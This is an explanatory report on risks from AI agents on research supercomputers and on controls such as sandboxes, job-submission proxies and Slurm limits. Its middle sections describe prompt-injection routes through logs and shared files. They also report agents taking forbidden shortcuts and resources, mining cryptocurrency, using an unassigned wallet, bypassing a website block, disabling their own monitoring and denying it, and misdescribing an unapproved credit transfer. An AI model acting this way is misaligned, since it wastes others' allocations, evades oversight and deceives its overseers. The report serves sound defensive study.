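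Data can also leave the facility without any malfunction. When the model runs on a company's servers, the harness has to send it data to work on. According to CARC, the provider receives the user's prompt, relevant file contents, proposed changes, command output and error messages at each step. Reading the wrong file once is enough to disclose it. This may harm collaborators with unpublished results or patients whose records are in a dataset, and deleting the local file doesn't remove any copy the provider has kept.

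The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, which covers an AI cluster at Harvard, says that cloud agents may handle only public data unless the user's school has an agreement with the provider. Most unpublished research code, data and results don't count as public, so without such an agreement, a chemist there who asked a cloud agent to debug an unpublished simulation could break the rule.

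LUMI warns that when an agent puts code directly into a command, other users on the same node may be able to read it. This warning doesn't come with recorded cases either.

### How much the public record can tell

The public accounts give fairly good evidence that agents add load to login nodes, but little evidence of anything worse at scientific facilities. Worse incidents may have happened without appearing in these accounts. Facilities publish outage notices to tell users when a service will be back, and have little reason to investigate publicly whose software caused the problem. Staff may not know that an agent was involved, since it uses a person's account.

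Agents can also make it harder for staff to learn what went wrong. Koch reported that researchers at CHTC now often ask an agent before they ask staff, so staff hear about problems later. By then the question may have changed. One user's email suggested checking the health of a background service that handles credentials, an idea Koch thought no user would have had alone. In another case, the agent's answer was right.

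Wider incident records don't fill the gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 18 from METR's own tests, three from an OpenAI post and two from anonymous companies. METR named no scientific computing facility among its sources. The catalogue covers only deliberate overreach, so it would leave out an agent that overloaded a login node without knowing it shouldn't. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

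Koch thinks most of these problems are old. Researchers ran heavy programs on login nodes and copied commands they didn't understand long before AI agents existed. Agents have made these problems bigger and faster, and rare faults easier to trigger. The events at Isambard-AI and in Maryland fit that view, since people with scripts could have caused nearly all of them. An agent that restarts processes that staff have killed fits it less well, although a badly written script can do that too.

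### When something the agent reads redirects it

A script does what its author wrote, regardless of the text in the files it processes. An agent may follow instructions in those files, because a language model can't reliably distinguish them from its user's instructions. Text that exploits this weakness to divert an agent from its user's request is called prompt injection.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, July 2026) describes how prompt injection could affect an agent on a supercomputer. Li, a computer scientist at Texas Tech University, uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that acts outside its assigned task because of something it encounters in ordinary operation, even though the user's account and the agent's own settings permit each separate action.

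In Li's example, an agent has to find out why a job in project A failed. Its user also belongs to project B. The agent must read the failed job's log, and text that someone has planted there leads it to open project B's files or start an unrelated job. The user is allowed to do either, so the system's records may show only permitted activity by a legitimate user.

The definition assumes that the user started the agent intentionally, for a specific task, and gave it valid access. It also assumes that the scheduler and the facility's control systems are trustworthy. The attacker is assumed to have no administrator rights and not to have altered the model, and can only influence something that the agent will read, run or receive. Li sets these conditions to distinguish the problem from an ordinary break-in. If an attacker must first steal a password or get around file permissions, access control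 has failed, and the facility already has defences designed for that.

Li sorts the places where a supercomputer is exposed into five groups:

| Group | Where the misleading text may be | What makes it a problem on a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Results, documentation or temporary files on shared storage | The text can stay there until an agent reads it, long after its author has logged out |
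| Scheduler output and logs | Output from a failed or related job | An agent that repairs jobs has to read logs and can often submit jobs, so it could spend the allocation |
| Tools and software modules | A tool's output, or just its description | A description can influence the agent before the tool has run |
| Access to several projects | Any material the agent reads for one project | The user may read both projects, so permission checks don't stop the agent |
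| Groups of agents | A message or file from another agent | Each agent's actions may look ordinary until someone compares them |

One entry on the list, membership of several projects, increases what a redirected agent can reach rather than giving misleading text a way in. The entries can also combine. For example, text in a shared file might lead one agent to pass protected data to another, which then sends it out in a normal request to its model provider over an approved, encrypted connection.

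A facility can't solve this by telling agents to ignore anything untrusted, because an agent needs the job's log to repair the job, even though that log might mislead it. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* reports that some users of Triton, a university cluster in Finland, have already started using agents to monitor Slurm and manage jobs.

Existing controls still reduce the risk, as Li acknowledges, but none of them records the agent's task. If the chemist's agent reads project B's files, the chemist may have asked it to compare the projects, the agent may have made a mistake, or someone may have planted an instruction. The file system would handle all three cases the same way.

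This also shows that the definition is hard to apply. Deciding whether an agent was hijacked requires knowing where its task ended, and research tasks often have no clear limits. A chemist who asks an agent to find out why a simulation behaves oddly may be pleased when it looks at related work in project B. Li leaves open how users should specify the limits of exploratory work, and how much the security results would depend on how they do so.

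### What researchers have measured

Li's position paper doesn't test any model or report success rates, so it can support a claim that the attack is possible, but not that it is common.

Researchers have published two relevant sets of measurements since July. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li et al., November) reports four staged attacks on supercomputer-style workflows. It measures how well a monitoring system detected the attacks, but not how often ordinary agents fall for them.

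*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) comes closer to measuring that, though not on a supercomputer. Hagverdiyev tested five small language models on 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each model began a legitimate task and then read material containing a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted the identical request under different credentials, one broad and the others limited to the task.

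With the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% of valid decisions for the most resistant model and 37.8% for the least resistant. It carried out no harmful requests with the limited credentials.

The experiment reused the same model decisions for each credential, so the credentials did not affect how often the models were misled. Across the five models, 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions, or about a third, fell outside the task. Of these, 1,649 succeeded with the broad credential, and the rest failed for reasons other than the credential's limits. A researcher's ordinary account resembles the broad credential because it allows far more than any one task needs.

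The percentages don't transfer to supercomputers. The models tested had about three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually power coding agents, and may be easier or harder to mislead than larger ones. Hagverdiyev wrote the scenarios by hand and says the rates apply only to them. Someone also had to specify in advance which actions and resources each task allowed, which is much easier for "summarise this file" than for an open-ended simulation study.

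In July, Li was still developing TaskBound, a benchmark to test agents directly on supercomputer tasks. It is modelled on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in settings such as email, banking and travel. TaskBound will instead use Slurm actions and project files, and will also check for silent changes to scientific settings. Each scenario will combine a user's task with an explicit policy on what the agent may do and an automatic check for violations. Li wants to measure whether the agent finishes the work, whether misleading material redirects it, and whether a defence helps without making the agent useless.

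The results should give facilities their first comparable figures for agents on this kind of work. Every scenario will come with a written policy, so the figures will be most informative about tasks with clear limits. They will be less informative about requests that come without a policy, such as the chemist's "run this simulation at three temperatures."

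## Might an agent take more computing power than its task needs?

An agent that misreads a script can waste a project's computing time, and a hijacked agent can use it for an attacker's purposes. Some AI safety researchers also worry that an agent might take extra computing power because having more would be useful to it. They use the term "resource acquisition" when an agent obtains computing power, access or money beyond what its user gave it for the task.

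An agent can use too much computing power by mistake, take extra resources to finish its assigned task, or seek resources for a goal that nobody assigned.

### Telling the cases apart

| Case | Example on a supercomputer | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending by mistake | The chemist's agent copies an old script and requests 200 nodes for each simulation instead of two. If the runs go no faster, they cost 900 node-hours instead of 9 | The agent never saw a limit or misread it, the extra nodes didn't improve the results, and the agent corrects the request when told |
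| Extra resources to finish the assigned task | The project runs out of hours before the run at 320 kelvin, so the agent charges that run to another of the chemist's projects | The agent knew about the limit, tried the permitted route first and took only what the task still needed |
| Resources for an end nobody assigned | After plotting the results, the agent keeps submitting jobs that mine cryptocurrency | The jobs do nothing for the task, they continue after it ends, and neither a person nor planted text asked for them |

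Slurm's accounting records would look much the same in all three cases, because each is a valid job under the chemist's account. The harness's log is more useful because it can show which files the agent read before it acted and what it told the chemist afterwards. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning can reveal that an agent knew about a limit, but it may be incomplete or wrong about why the agent acted.

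A controlled test can give better evidence of why an agent takes extra computing power. Researchers can put the agent in the same situation many times and change one thing, such as whether extra node-hours would help with the task. If the agent takes them only when they would help, it is probably trying to finish the task, but if it takes them regardless, it may be confused or may be taking them for another purpose.

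An agent can take more computing power than its task needs by mistake. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that an agent asked to scan a hobbyists' network rented five large machines from Amazon's cloud and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Cross blames the lack of a spending limit, and the agent seems to have chosen the machines through poor judgment rather than because it wanted them for another purpose.

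### Why almost any goal might make resources useful

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, since nearly everything takes energy, materials or computing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with so many final goals that Bostrom expected very different agents to converge on them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Applied to computing power, the argument has four premises:

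1. The agent chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. For most goals, more computing power makes success more likely.
3. The agent can recognise this and can obtain more.
4. Nothing else that influences its choices, such as a rule against it, outweighs the gain.

If all four are true, the agent will try to get more computing power, almost whatever its goal is.

Alexander Turner and colleagues made the phrase "most goals" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Suppose one path leads to a single final state and another leads to a junction that leads to three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four final states from best to worst. In 18 of them the best state lies beyond the junction, so an agent that makes the best possible choices goes to the junction. Turner and colleagues proved more generally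 that, under certain symmetries, keeping more options open is the best choice for most ways of assigning the rewards. A bigger computing allocation is like the junction, because it lets a project run everything a smaller one would allow, and more.

The theorem counts all possible rewards equally, but developers don't pick a model's goals at random. It also assumes that agents choose perfectly, and language models don't. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

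Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim. But Tarsney doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, whether 10,000 node-hours or access to a rival group's unpublished data gives an agent more power depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, a chance that an agent confined to one user's account doesn't have.

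The premise that more computing helps an agent is harder to defend for limited tasks. A request to "run this simulation at three temperatures" is finished after three runs, and another thousand nodes would add nothing. A defender of the premise could reply that an agent can nearly always use more computing to check its work, and that many research requests have no natural end. If a chemist asks for a melting point "as accurately as possible", every extra run helps a little.

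The main objection to the last premise is that developers can train a model to respect limits even when breaking them would help. A model that does so reliably won't take extra computing hours. But training can also accidentally reward breaking limits if grading is based only on whether the agent succeeded.

The argument that an agent will take extra computing power is more convincing when the extra power helps with an assigned task than when it serves some other end. A user's ordinary request is enough to give the agent a reason to seek more power for its task. For an agent to mine cryptocurrency for itself, training would also have to give it some purpose that nobody assigned. Even if the argument is right, researchers can't use it to predict how often agents will do either, so they have to measure that.

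### Whether agents can, and whether they do

Researchers first looked at whether AI systems could obtain more computing power. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists several abilities an AI system would need to spread and adapt on its own, including making money and using it to obtain more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later measured some of these abilities with 11 simplified tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

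AISI's wider set of tasks includes passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. Newer models can probably do more. The tests measured only ability, so they don't show whether a model would do any of this unasked.

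*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and measured how inclined the models were to take the shortcut. Two of the tasks resemble situations that could arise on a shared supercomputer. In one, the agent has to submit a GPU training job before a deadline. It can request more quota for its assigned account or submit the job under a more privileged account that isn't assigned to it. In the other, a team is short of cloud credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the required approval.

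Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked what the agent had changed, so the count mostly didn't depend on judging its motives. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Some of these runs broke no rule, because two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut. The reported differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two.

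Agents took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers had blocked that procedure. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it much less often if it didn't help with the task.

The agents' records also suggest that most of this was deliberate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases with the help of other AI models and found that in 83 the agent took the shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those it had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had already opened a document that set out the rules or limits. This is good evidence that some agents knowingly take extra resources to finish an assigned task. The researchers found no direct evidence of agents planning against their users' interests.

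The results varied greatly by model and task. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. Three tasks, including the cloud-credits task, accounted for 73 cases. The other four produced 13 cases in 960 runs, and they included the GPU job, the task closest to ordinary supercomputing.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found low rates. They had seven models administer a simulated Linux machine for a total of 2,800 tasks, and another model judged whether they had done more than each task required. The judge's scores for resource acquisition averaged 0.87% before correction for its errors. After correction, the rate of power-seeking as a whole, which includes resisting shutdown and hiding actions, ranged from 0 to 5.6% across the models.

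Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attributed some of this to confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without being asked and guessed what that task required. A facility could easily mistake this for a deliberate attempt to acquire computing power.

Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged it in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. No task allowed more than 25 steps, but a simulation campaign can take far more, so power-seeking might be more common there. However, the models in both studies are no longer the newest.

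### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

The best-known report of an agent using computing power for something nobody requested is about ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in.

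The alerts kept returning, so the team compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and, in one instance, had opened a connection that let an outside computer in. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

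The ROME case is the closest published match to an agent seeking resources for a purpose nobody assigned, but it is weak evidence that the agent did so deliberately. The team doesn't quote any of the model's reasoning, say how many times it mined cryptocurrency, or identify who would have received the coins. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects", but mining is only useful to an agent that can spend the proceeds, and nothing in the account indicates that ROME could.

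Other explanations are possible. ROME was learning by trial and error, which can produce strange actions that serve no purpose, or it might have run someone else's code that contained a mining program. The GPUs already belonged to the training run, so the agent diverted computing power but did not obtain more from outside.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the team responded by tightening restrictions and creating training examples in which an agent faces similar temptations and finishes its work safely.

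### OpenAI's disclosed incidents

A payment made by an OpenAI model is better evidence of deliberate acquisition. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents of agent misbehaviour by 16 October 2026. During a test on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and used it to make a payment and complete the task.

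In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then argued that the wallet's details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned". OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September. If this reasoning is a fair guide, the model considered the limit and went past it anyway. It did so to finish an assigned task, and nothing in the report suggests that the money was for anything else.

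The other incidents reported in detail involve access or oversight, not computing power. In one, a government website blocked a model's request, but the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks earlier training may have rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating in this way.

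In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a hacking test. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had assigned the test and had deliberately removed or reduced some of the usual safety limits, so the models weren't pursuing a goal of their own. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers a serious problem other than resource acquisition, in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and one agent then denied it.

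Persistence may partly explain why an agent would take more computing power than its task needs. OpenAI designed one internal model to work on its own for very long periods, then paused access to it after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, writes that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that the model also persisted when it met the limits of its sandbox. Researchers who leave an agent to run simulations overnight also want it not to give up.

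These disclosures can't show how common such conduct is, because OpenAI chose what to publish and the 19 incidents could come from thousands of runs or many millions.

### People who mined on research machines

People were mining cryptocurrency on research computers long before anyone reported an agent doing it. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of publicly funded supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests.

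Outsiders have also taken computing power without permission. In May 2020 the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, warned that attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to mine cryptocurrency in academic data centres.

The miner in these cases has a clear motive, which is to keep the coins. The American researcher's mining cost far more than it earned, but somebody else paid for it. An agent has no obvious use for coins unless it can spend them, for example on cloud computing. A facility that finds a mining job should therefore suspect the account's owner or a thief before it suspects an agent acting for itself. Even if an agent did submit the job, a person may have told it to.

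### When a facility awards computing time instead of selling it

Cloud companies will usually keep renting machines to a customer who can pay. National laboratories mostly award computing time to approved projects, so an agent with money, even stolen money, can't simply buy more time on a supercomputer like Frontier. This limits how much time it can get, but it could still try to get more in other ways.

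The easiest way for an agent to take more computing power is to use more of its own project's award. If the chemist's agent runs each melting simulation ten times to reduce the statistical error, it uses 90 node-hours instead of 9. The chemist may welcome the better data or object to the extra use, and unless the request set a limit, it's hard to say whether the agent exceeded its task. Either way, colleagues on the project lose those hours. An agent could also do unrelated work on nodes already reserved for its job, as ROME did with GPUs reserved for training, and this wouldn't necessarily increase the node-hours charged to the project.

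An agent can also use computing time allocated to its user's other projects. In the chemist's job script, it would only have to change the line that names the project to charge. Slurm will normally accept any project the chemist belongs to, although at Oak Ridge the work would fall outside that project's approved scope.

The experiments bear most directly on this route. A project with no computing hours left resembles the blocked procedure in *Instrumental Choices*, which made agents far more likely to take a shortcut. A user may create the same temptation by telling an agent to keep going until the work is finished when the project is almost out of hours. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. When they gave the models an accepted way to report that they were stuck, the number of runs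 with a shortcut fell from 13 of 18 to 4 of 18.

Finally, an agent could draft a request for more time. This is legitimate if the principal investigator asked for it, and people at the facility still decide whether to grant the request. But the draft could misstate what the project has used or why it needs more. In *Instrumental Choices*, one model took credits without approval and then described this as a "finance-approved credit transfer". A principal investigator who signed a request containing a claim like that would obtain public computing time on false grounds, perhaps without knowing it.

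## How can an agent's files, jobs and spending be limited?

A cap on an agent's node-hours works the same way whether the agent misread a script, followed instructions planted in text it read, or sought extra computing power. Facility staff can therefore set a cap without first deciding which of these is likely.

An agent meets limits in roughly this order: instructions in text files, a sandbox around its commands, checks on each job it submits, and Slurm's own limits. On a login node, Linux also restricts its memory and processor time. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to running sandboxed agents on Slurm clusters, sorts protections by who controls them. Users set up "self-serve" protections, which guard against accidents and stray behaviour as long as the user keeps them on. Administrators control "admin-enforced" protections, which are supposed to hold even if the user or the agent does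 not cooperate.

### Instructions and site-wide settings

Purdue RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* reproduces the instruction files for AI agents on a cluster called Gautschi. In these files, RCAC tells agents to give every job a project account, a partition and a time limit, and to ask the user before they delete directories recursively or cancel jobs in bulk. For numbers that change, such as storage quotas and account balances, the files include the command to look up the current value. RCAC generates each cluster's files from one set of data, so an agent on Gautschi is less likely to request a partition that exists only on another machine.

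Files like these barely hinder legitimate work, but the model may not follow them. Ross, at Wisconsin's CHTC, illustrated this problem with a picture in which a "no badguys allowed" sign had replaced the defensive walls. Harnesses also vary in how they treat the files, and users can override them.

Permission settings are stricter because the harness applies them, rather than the model. They list which commands run freely, which need the user's approval and which the harness refuses. RCAC stopped supplying these settings because it couldn't rely on them to control users' own installations.

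CARC, at USC, supplies a safety layer that sits on top of Claude Code and Codex, and calls the whole layer a harness. It includes a rules file like Purdue's and a fixed list of actions that are always blocked, such as reading the user's private SSH keys. It also includes a small program that checks each shell command or file action before it runs, then blocks it, allows it or asks the user, and logs the decision.

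CARC needs that program because a fixed list can't account for where a command runs. Starting a parallel calculation with `mpirun` is normal on a compute node, but doing it on a login node is inconsiderate to other users. On a login node, the program blocks the command and returns an instruction to move the work into a Slurm job. Running a plain Python script there requires one confirmation from the user, while file edits and routine Git commands need none. The main drawback for legitimate work is that the agent must wait for the user at each job submission and each push to a code repository.

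CARC tested the program with hundreds of invented requests and checked that it gave the expected answer to each, without running the commands. During a maintenance window, staff then ran the agents through more than 60 real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules based on the results. This is more testing than most facilities describe. The tests show that the program handles the cases its developers thought of, but CARC gives no figures for what it missed in the scenarios or how it has performed since.

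The settings files belong to the system administrator, so users can't loosen them in the version CARC supports. CARC acknowledges that a cluster would also need controls on the network and on credentials to cover users' own copies. CARC and RCAC therefore agree about what a settings file can do. CARC's file will catch honest mistakes by people who use the installed version, which is probably worth having as long as nobody relies on it to prevent all misuse.

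Ross expects people to make that mistake. They may conclude that a command was safe because nothing stopped it, or that a job was reasonable because it fitted the quota. Ross applied this objection to hard limits as well as to advice, and regards the loss of personal responsibility as one of the largest risks of AI in general. This is a facilitator's opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests that staff should tell users what a safeguard doesn't check.

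### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can do, whatever the model decides. NERSC distinguishes it from an approval setting, which only determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Many harnesses offer roughly the same three modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do | Where it fits | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and suggest changes | Reviewing code or a failed job's log | The user has to make every change |
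| Workspace-write | Also edit files in its working directory and run routine commands there | Ordinary development | Files elsewhere need copying in, or an approval |
| Full access | Anything the user's account can do | Only inside an isolated environment, such as a container | Someone has to build the container and choose what goes into it |

NERSC recommends workspace-write on Perlmutter. It tells users with files in shared project storage to copy them into a fresh directory in their home or scratch space, start the agent there and save versions often with Git. If the agent ruins the chemist's scripts, the chemist loses only the work since the last saved version, and colleagues still have the originals. Scripts take seconds to copy, but a huge dataset could take hours and fill a quota, so it makes more sense to leave the data outside that directory, where the agent can read but not change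 it.

The boundary also has to cover every process the agent starts. Besides using the harness's own editor, an agent usually also runs tests, compilers and scripts, each of which is a new process that can write files. If the sandbox covered only the editor, a faulty clean-up script could still delete a colleague's directory. NERSC therefore advises that these child processes inherit the same rules, because otherwise the boundary is "much weaker than it appears".

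A sandbox on one node is not enough for an agent that submits batch jobs, because Slurm starts those jobs, usually on a different node, and they are not child processes of the harness. Simeon's *Running a Personal OpenClaw AI Assistant on Engaging* describes how to run an open-source agent on a cluster at MIT. By default, the agent works in a container where it can see its own program directory, its saved state and a temporary directory, but not the user's home directory or SSH keys. Users can let the agent submit Slurm jobs, but Simeon warns that these run outside the container with all of the user's permissions, and recommends the option only for tasks that the user trusts and has reviewed.

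Network limits are harder to choose because research agents legitimately go online to read documentation, install packages and download papers, often through a university's subscription. *Admin Hardening Options* recommends leaving the ordinary web open and blocking particular destinations, such as SSH connections to other machines and the facility's internal services. Administrators can apply such rules to a group of processes. Alternatively, the sandbox can have no network connection of its own and pass every request to an outside program that checks and logs the destination. Most, but not all, common tools work with this setup.

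These rules control where an agent connects, not what it sends, so they don't stop it from sending unpublished data to its model's provider. NERSC's stricter option is a container with no network access. But a harness that uses a company's model has to reach that company, so the network ban has to apply to the commands the agent runs and leave the harness one connection to the company.

### Checks before a job enters the queue

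Since a submitted job can run outside the sandbox, some developers use a proxy to check the agent's requests before they reach the scheduler. *Chaperon* describes one for Slurm. The sandbox contains no working Slurm credentials. When the agent runs `sbatch`, a stand-in command passes the request to a process outside the sandbox that has the credentials.

That process first checks that the job's working directory is inside the project's directory. It then rejects any option that isn't on its list of about 40 allowed options. If the request passes, the process wraps the job script so that it runs inside the same kind of sandbox on the compute node, then submits it. It also labels the job, so that by default the agent can see and cancel only jobs that sandboxed agents submitted from the same project directory. It logs each request's options and directory but not the script's text, which could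 contain passwords or patient data.

An allowed request looks like ordinary Slurm to the agent, but less common work may be blocked. The proxy refuses some interactive sessions and Slurm's own container option, and a workflow that needs an unlisted option will fail until someone adds it. The developers describe the proxy as best-effort, say that nobody has formally audited it, and advise sites to test it before relying on it. Its documented checks mostly concern files and options, so a pointless 64-node job could pass them.

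A fixed template gives an agent fewer choices. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulating atoms and molecules on supercomputers such as Japan's Fugaku. A person writes the job script in advance and leaves a few blanks, which in the published example are the numbers of nodes, processes per node and threads. The agent can fill in the blanks but can't rewrite the script. It has no shell, no direct access to the scheduler and no general access to files. The example fixes the time limit at two hours but leaves the number of nodes open, so a facility would still need to cap it.

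A simple, strict form of allowed-program list limits the agent to tools that each run a fixed calculation. For example, a tool might compute the energy of a water molecule and let the agent choose only the grid spacing. This suits work that a group repeats, but Dawson and colleagues found it too rigid for research. To find the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, a chemist may have to compare approximations, treat isolated atoms differently and repeat runs at finer resolution. Each variation needs another tool or a more complicated one, and the agent can't add a step that nobody planned for.

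LARA-HPC lets the agent write new simulation code but requires the code to pass a dry run before submission. In a dry run, the simulation program reads the input, sets up the calculation and estimates how much memory it will need, but skips the part that takes the most computing. One test input gave a hydrogen atom a magnetic setting that requires more than the atom's single electron. The code was valid Python, but the dry run rejected it with an explanation that gave the agent enough information to correct it.

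A dry run can also show how many nodes a job needs. Dawson and colleagues asked the agent about a water molecule on a titanium dioxide surface, a system of 291 atoms. They planned to run four processes per Fugaku node and allowed 26 GB of memory per node, or 6,656 MB per process. The dry run estimated 6,935 MB per process on eight nodes, which was over the limit, and 5,473 MB on ten, so the agent recommended ten. On eight nodes, the job might have waited in the queue and then run out of memory.

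These examples show that a dry run can catch real errors, but they don't show how often. Dawson and colleagues argue that even a 95% success rate would be too low for supercomputers, but they present only two use cases, with no success rate for LARA-HPC and no comparison with an agent that works without dry runs. They accept that a calculation can pass and still use a poor method or waste computing time. A further review stage is meant to catch these problems, but they haven't fully built it. The approach also depends on simulation programs that have a good dry-run mode and clear error messages, and many research codes may have neither.

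*Diamond Agent*, the service that operates several supercomputers for one user, lets the agent propose a range of resources for a job, but fixed rules determine whether it is submitted. The rules check the time limit, job size, number of retries and whether the predicted charge fits within the share of the allocation that the user has permitted for that task. When the developers requested an impossible amount of memory, the rules rejected the job at every site.

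The developers also tested the agent's proposals on three small workloads. For one training job, the agent suggested up to four GPUs. The job took 58 seconds from submission to finish on one GPU and 345 seconds on four, mostly because it waited in the queue. An agent that requests as much as might help can therefore slow down its own user as well as everyone else. The service doesn't sandbox the code it runs. The developers leave limits on cumulative use to future work, so an agent could submit one job after another without breaking the limit for any single task.

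A facility could also refuse any program that isn't on an approved list. That would work for a group that always uses the same simulation package, but most research groups write or modify programs, and their newest code would not be on the list. The list's contents also matter, since approving a general command shell approves nearly everything. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) reports that the company Enclawed's submission check refused the forbidden jobs and allowed the legitimate ones, but this was a vendor's test on a single machine.

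### What Slurm can stop

Take a project with 100,000 node-hours and an agent that keeps submitting useless jobs, each of which runs on 64 nodes for two hours. One job costs 64 × 2, or 128 node-hours, so the award covers 781 of them. How quickly they use it up depends on how many run at once:

- Five jobs use 5 × 64, or 320, node-hours every hour. The award lasts 312.5 hours, or about 13 days.
- Fifty jobs use 3,200 node-hours every hour. The award lasts 31.25 hours.

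An agent that started fifty 64-node jobs at 5 p.m. on a Friday would use up the award by about 12:15 a.m. on Sunday, before most people had checked on it. The jobs would occupy 3,200 nodes, about a third of Frontier. On a busy machine the queue would slow the agent down, but a facility shouldn't rely on that.

Slurm has several limits that could help. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, from the company that develops Slurm, staff can apply them to a single user within a project or to the whole project. The limits do different things when an agent reaches them:

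| Limit | What Slurm does | Effect on this agent | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs running at once | Holds further jobs in the queue | A limit of five stretches 31 hours to 13 days | A study made of hundreds of short runs takes longer |
| Jobs submitted at once | Refuses new ones until others finish | Keeps the queue short but doesn't stop the spending | Users have to come back to submit the rest |
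| Time per job | Refuses longer jobs | None if the limit is two hours or more | Long simulations have to save their progress and restart |
| Total use | Starts no more jobs | A budget of 2,000 node-hours allows 15 jobs | Useful work stops too, until staff raise the budget |

Only the last limit caps the total loss. Fifteen jobs use 1,920 node-hours, and a sixteenth would bring the total to 2,048, which is over the cap. The project loses about 2% of its award whether the jobs run five at a time over six hours or all at once in two.

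A Slurm setting called "safe" determines whether the sixteenth job starts. When it is on, Slurm starts a job only if the budget covers the job's full time limit. Otherwise, Slurm starts jobs until total usage reaches the budget, then kills any still running. A sixteenth job running alone would then use the remaining 80 node-hours in an hour and a quarter and be killed, probably without producing anything useful.

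Under the safe setting, requesting more time than a job needs can delay its start. If the chemist requests 24 hours for a 64-node job as a precaution, it can't start until 1,536 node-hours of the budget are available, even if it will finish in two hours.

Staff also have to configure the budget correctly. Slurm enforces these user and project limits only if staff turn enforcement on. It can also gradually reduce the recorded total of past use. If the total halves every week, 1,920 node-hours count as 960 after seven idle days, which leaves room for eight more useless jobs. Staff can turn this reduction off. Limits can also conflict. In one of SchedMD's examples, a user is limited to four running jobs but the partition's rules allow 20, and Slurm applies the limit of 20.

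Removing a user from the project in Slurm's database cancels their running and queued jobs. This will stop an agent quickly, but it will also stop any useful jobs the same person had running. Lowering a limit doesn't cancel jobs that are already running.

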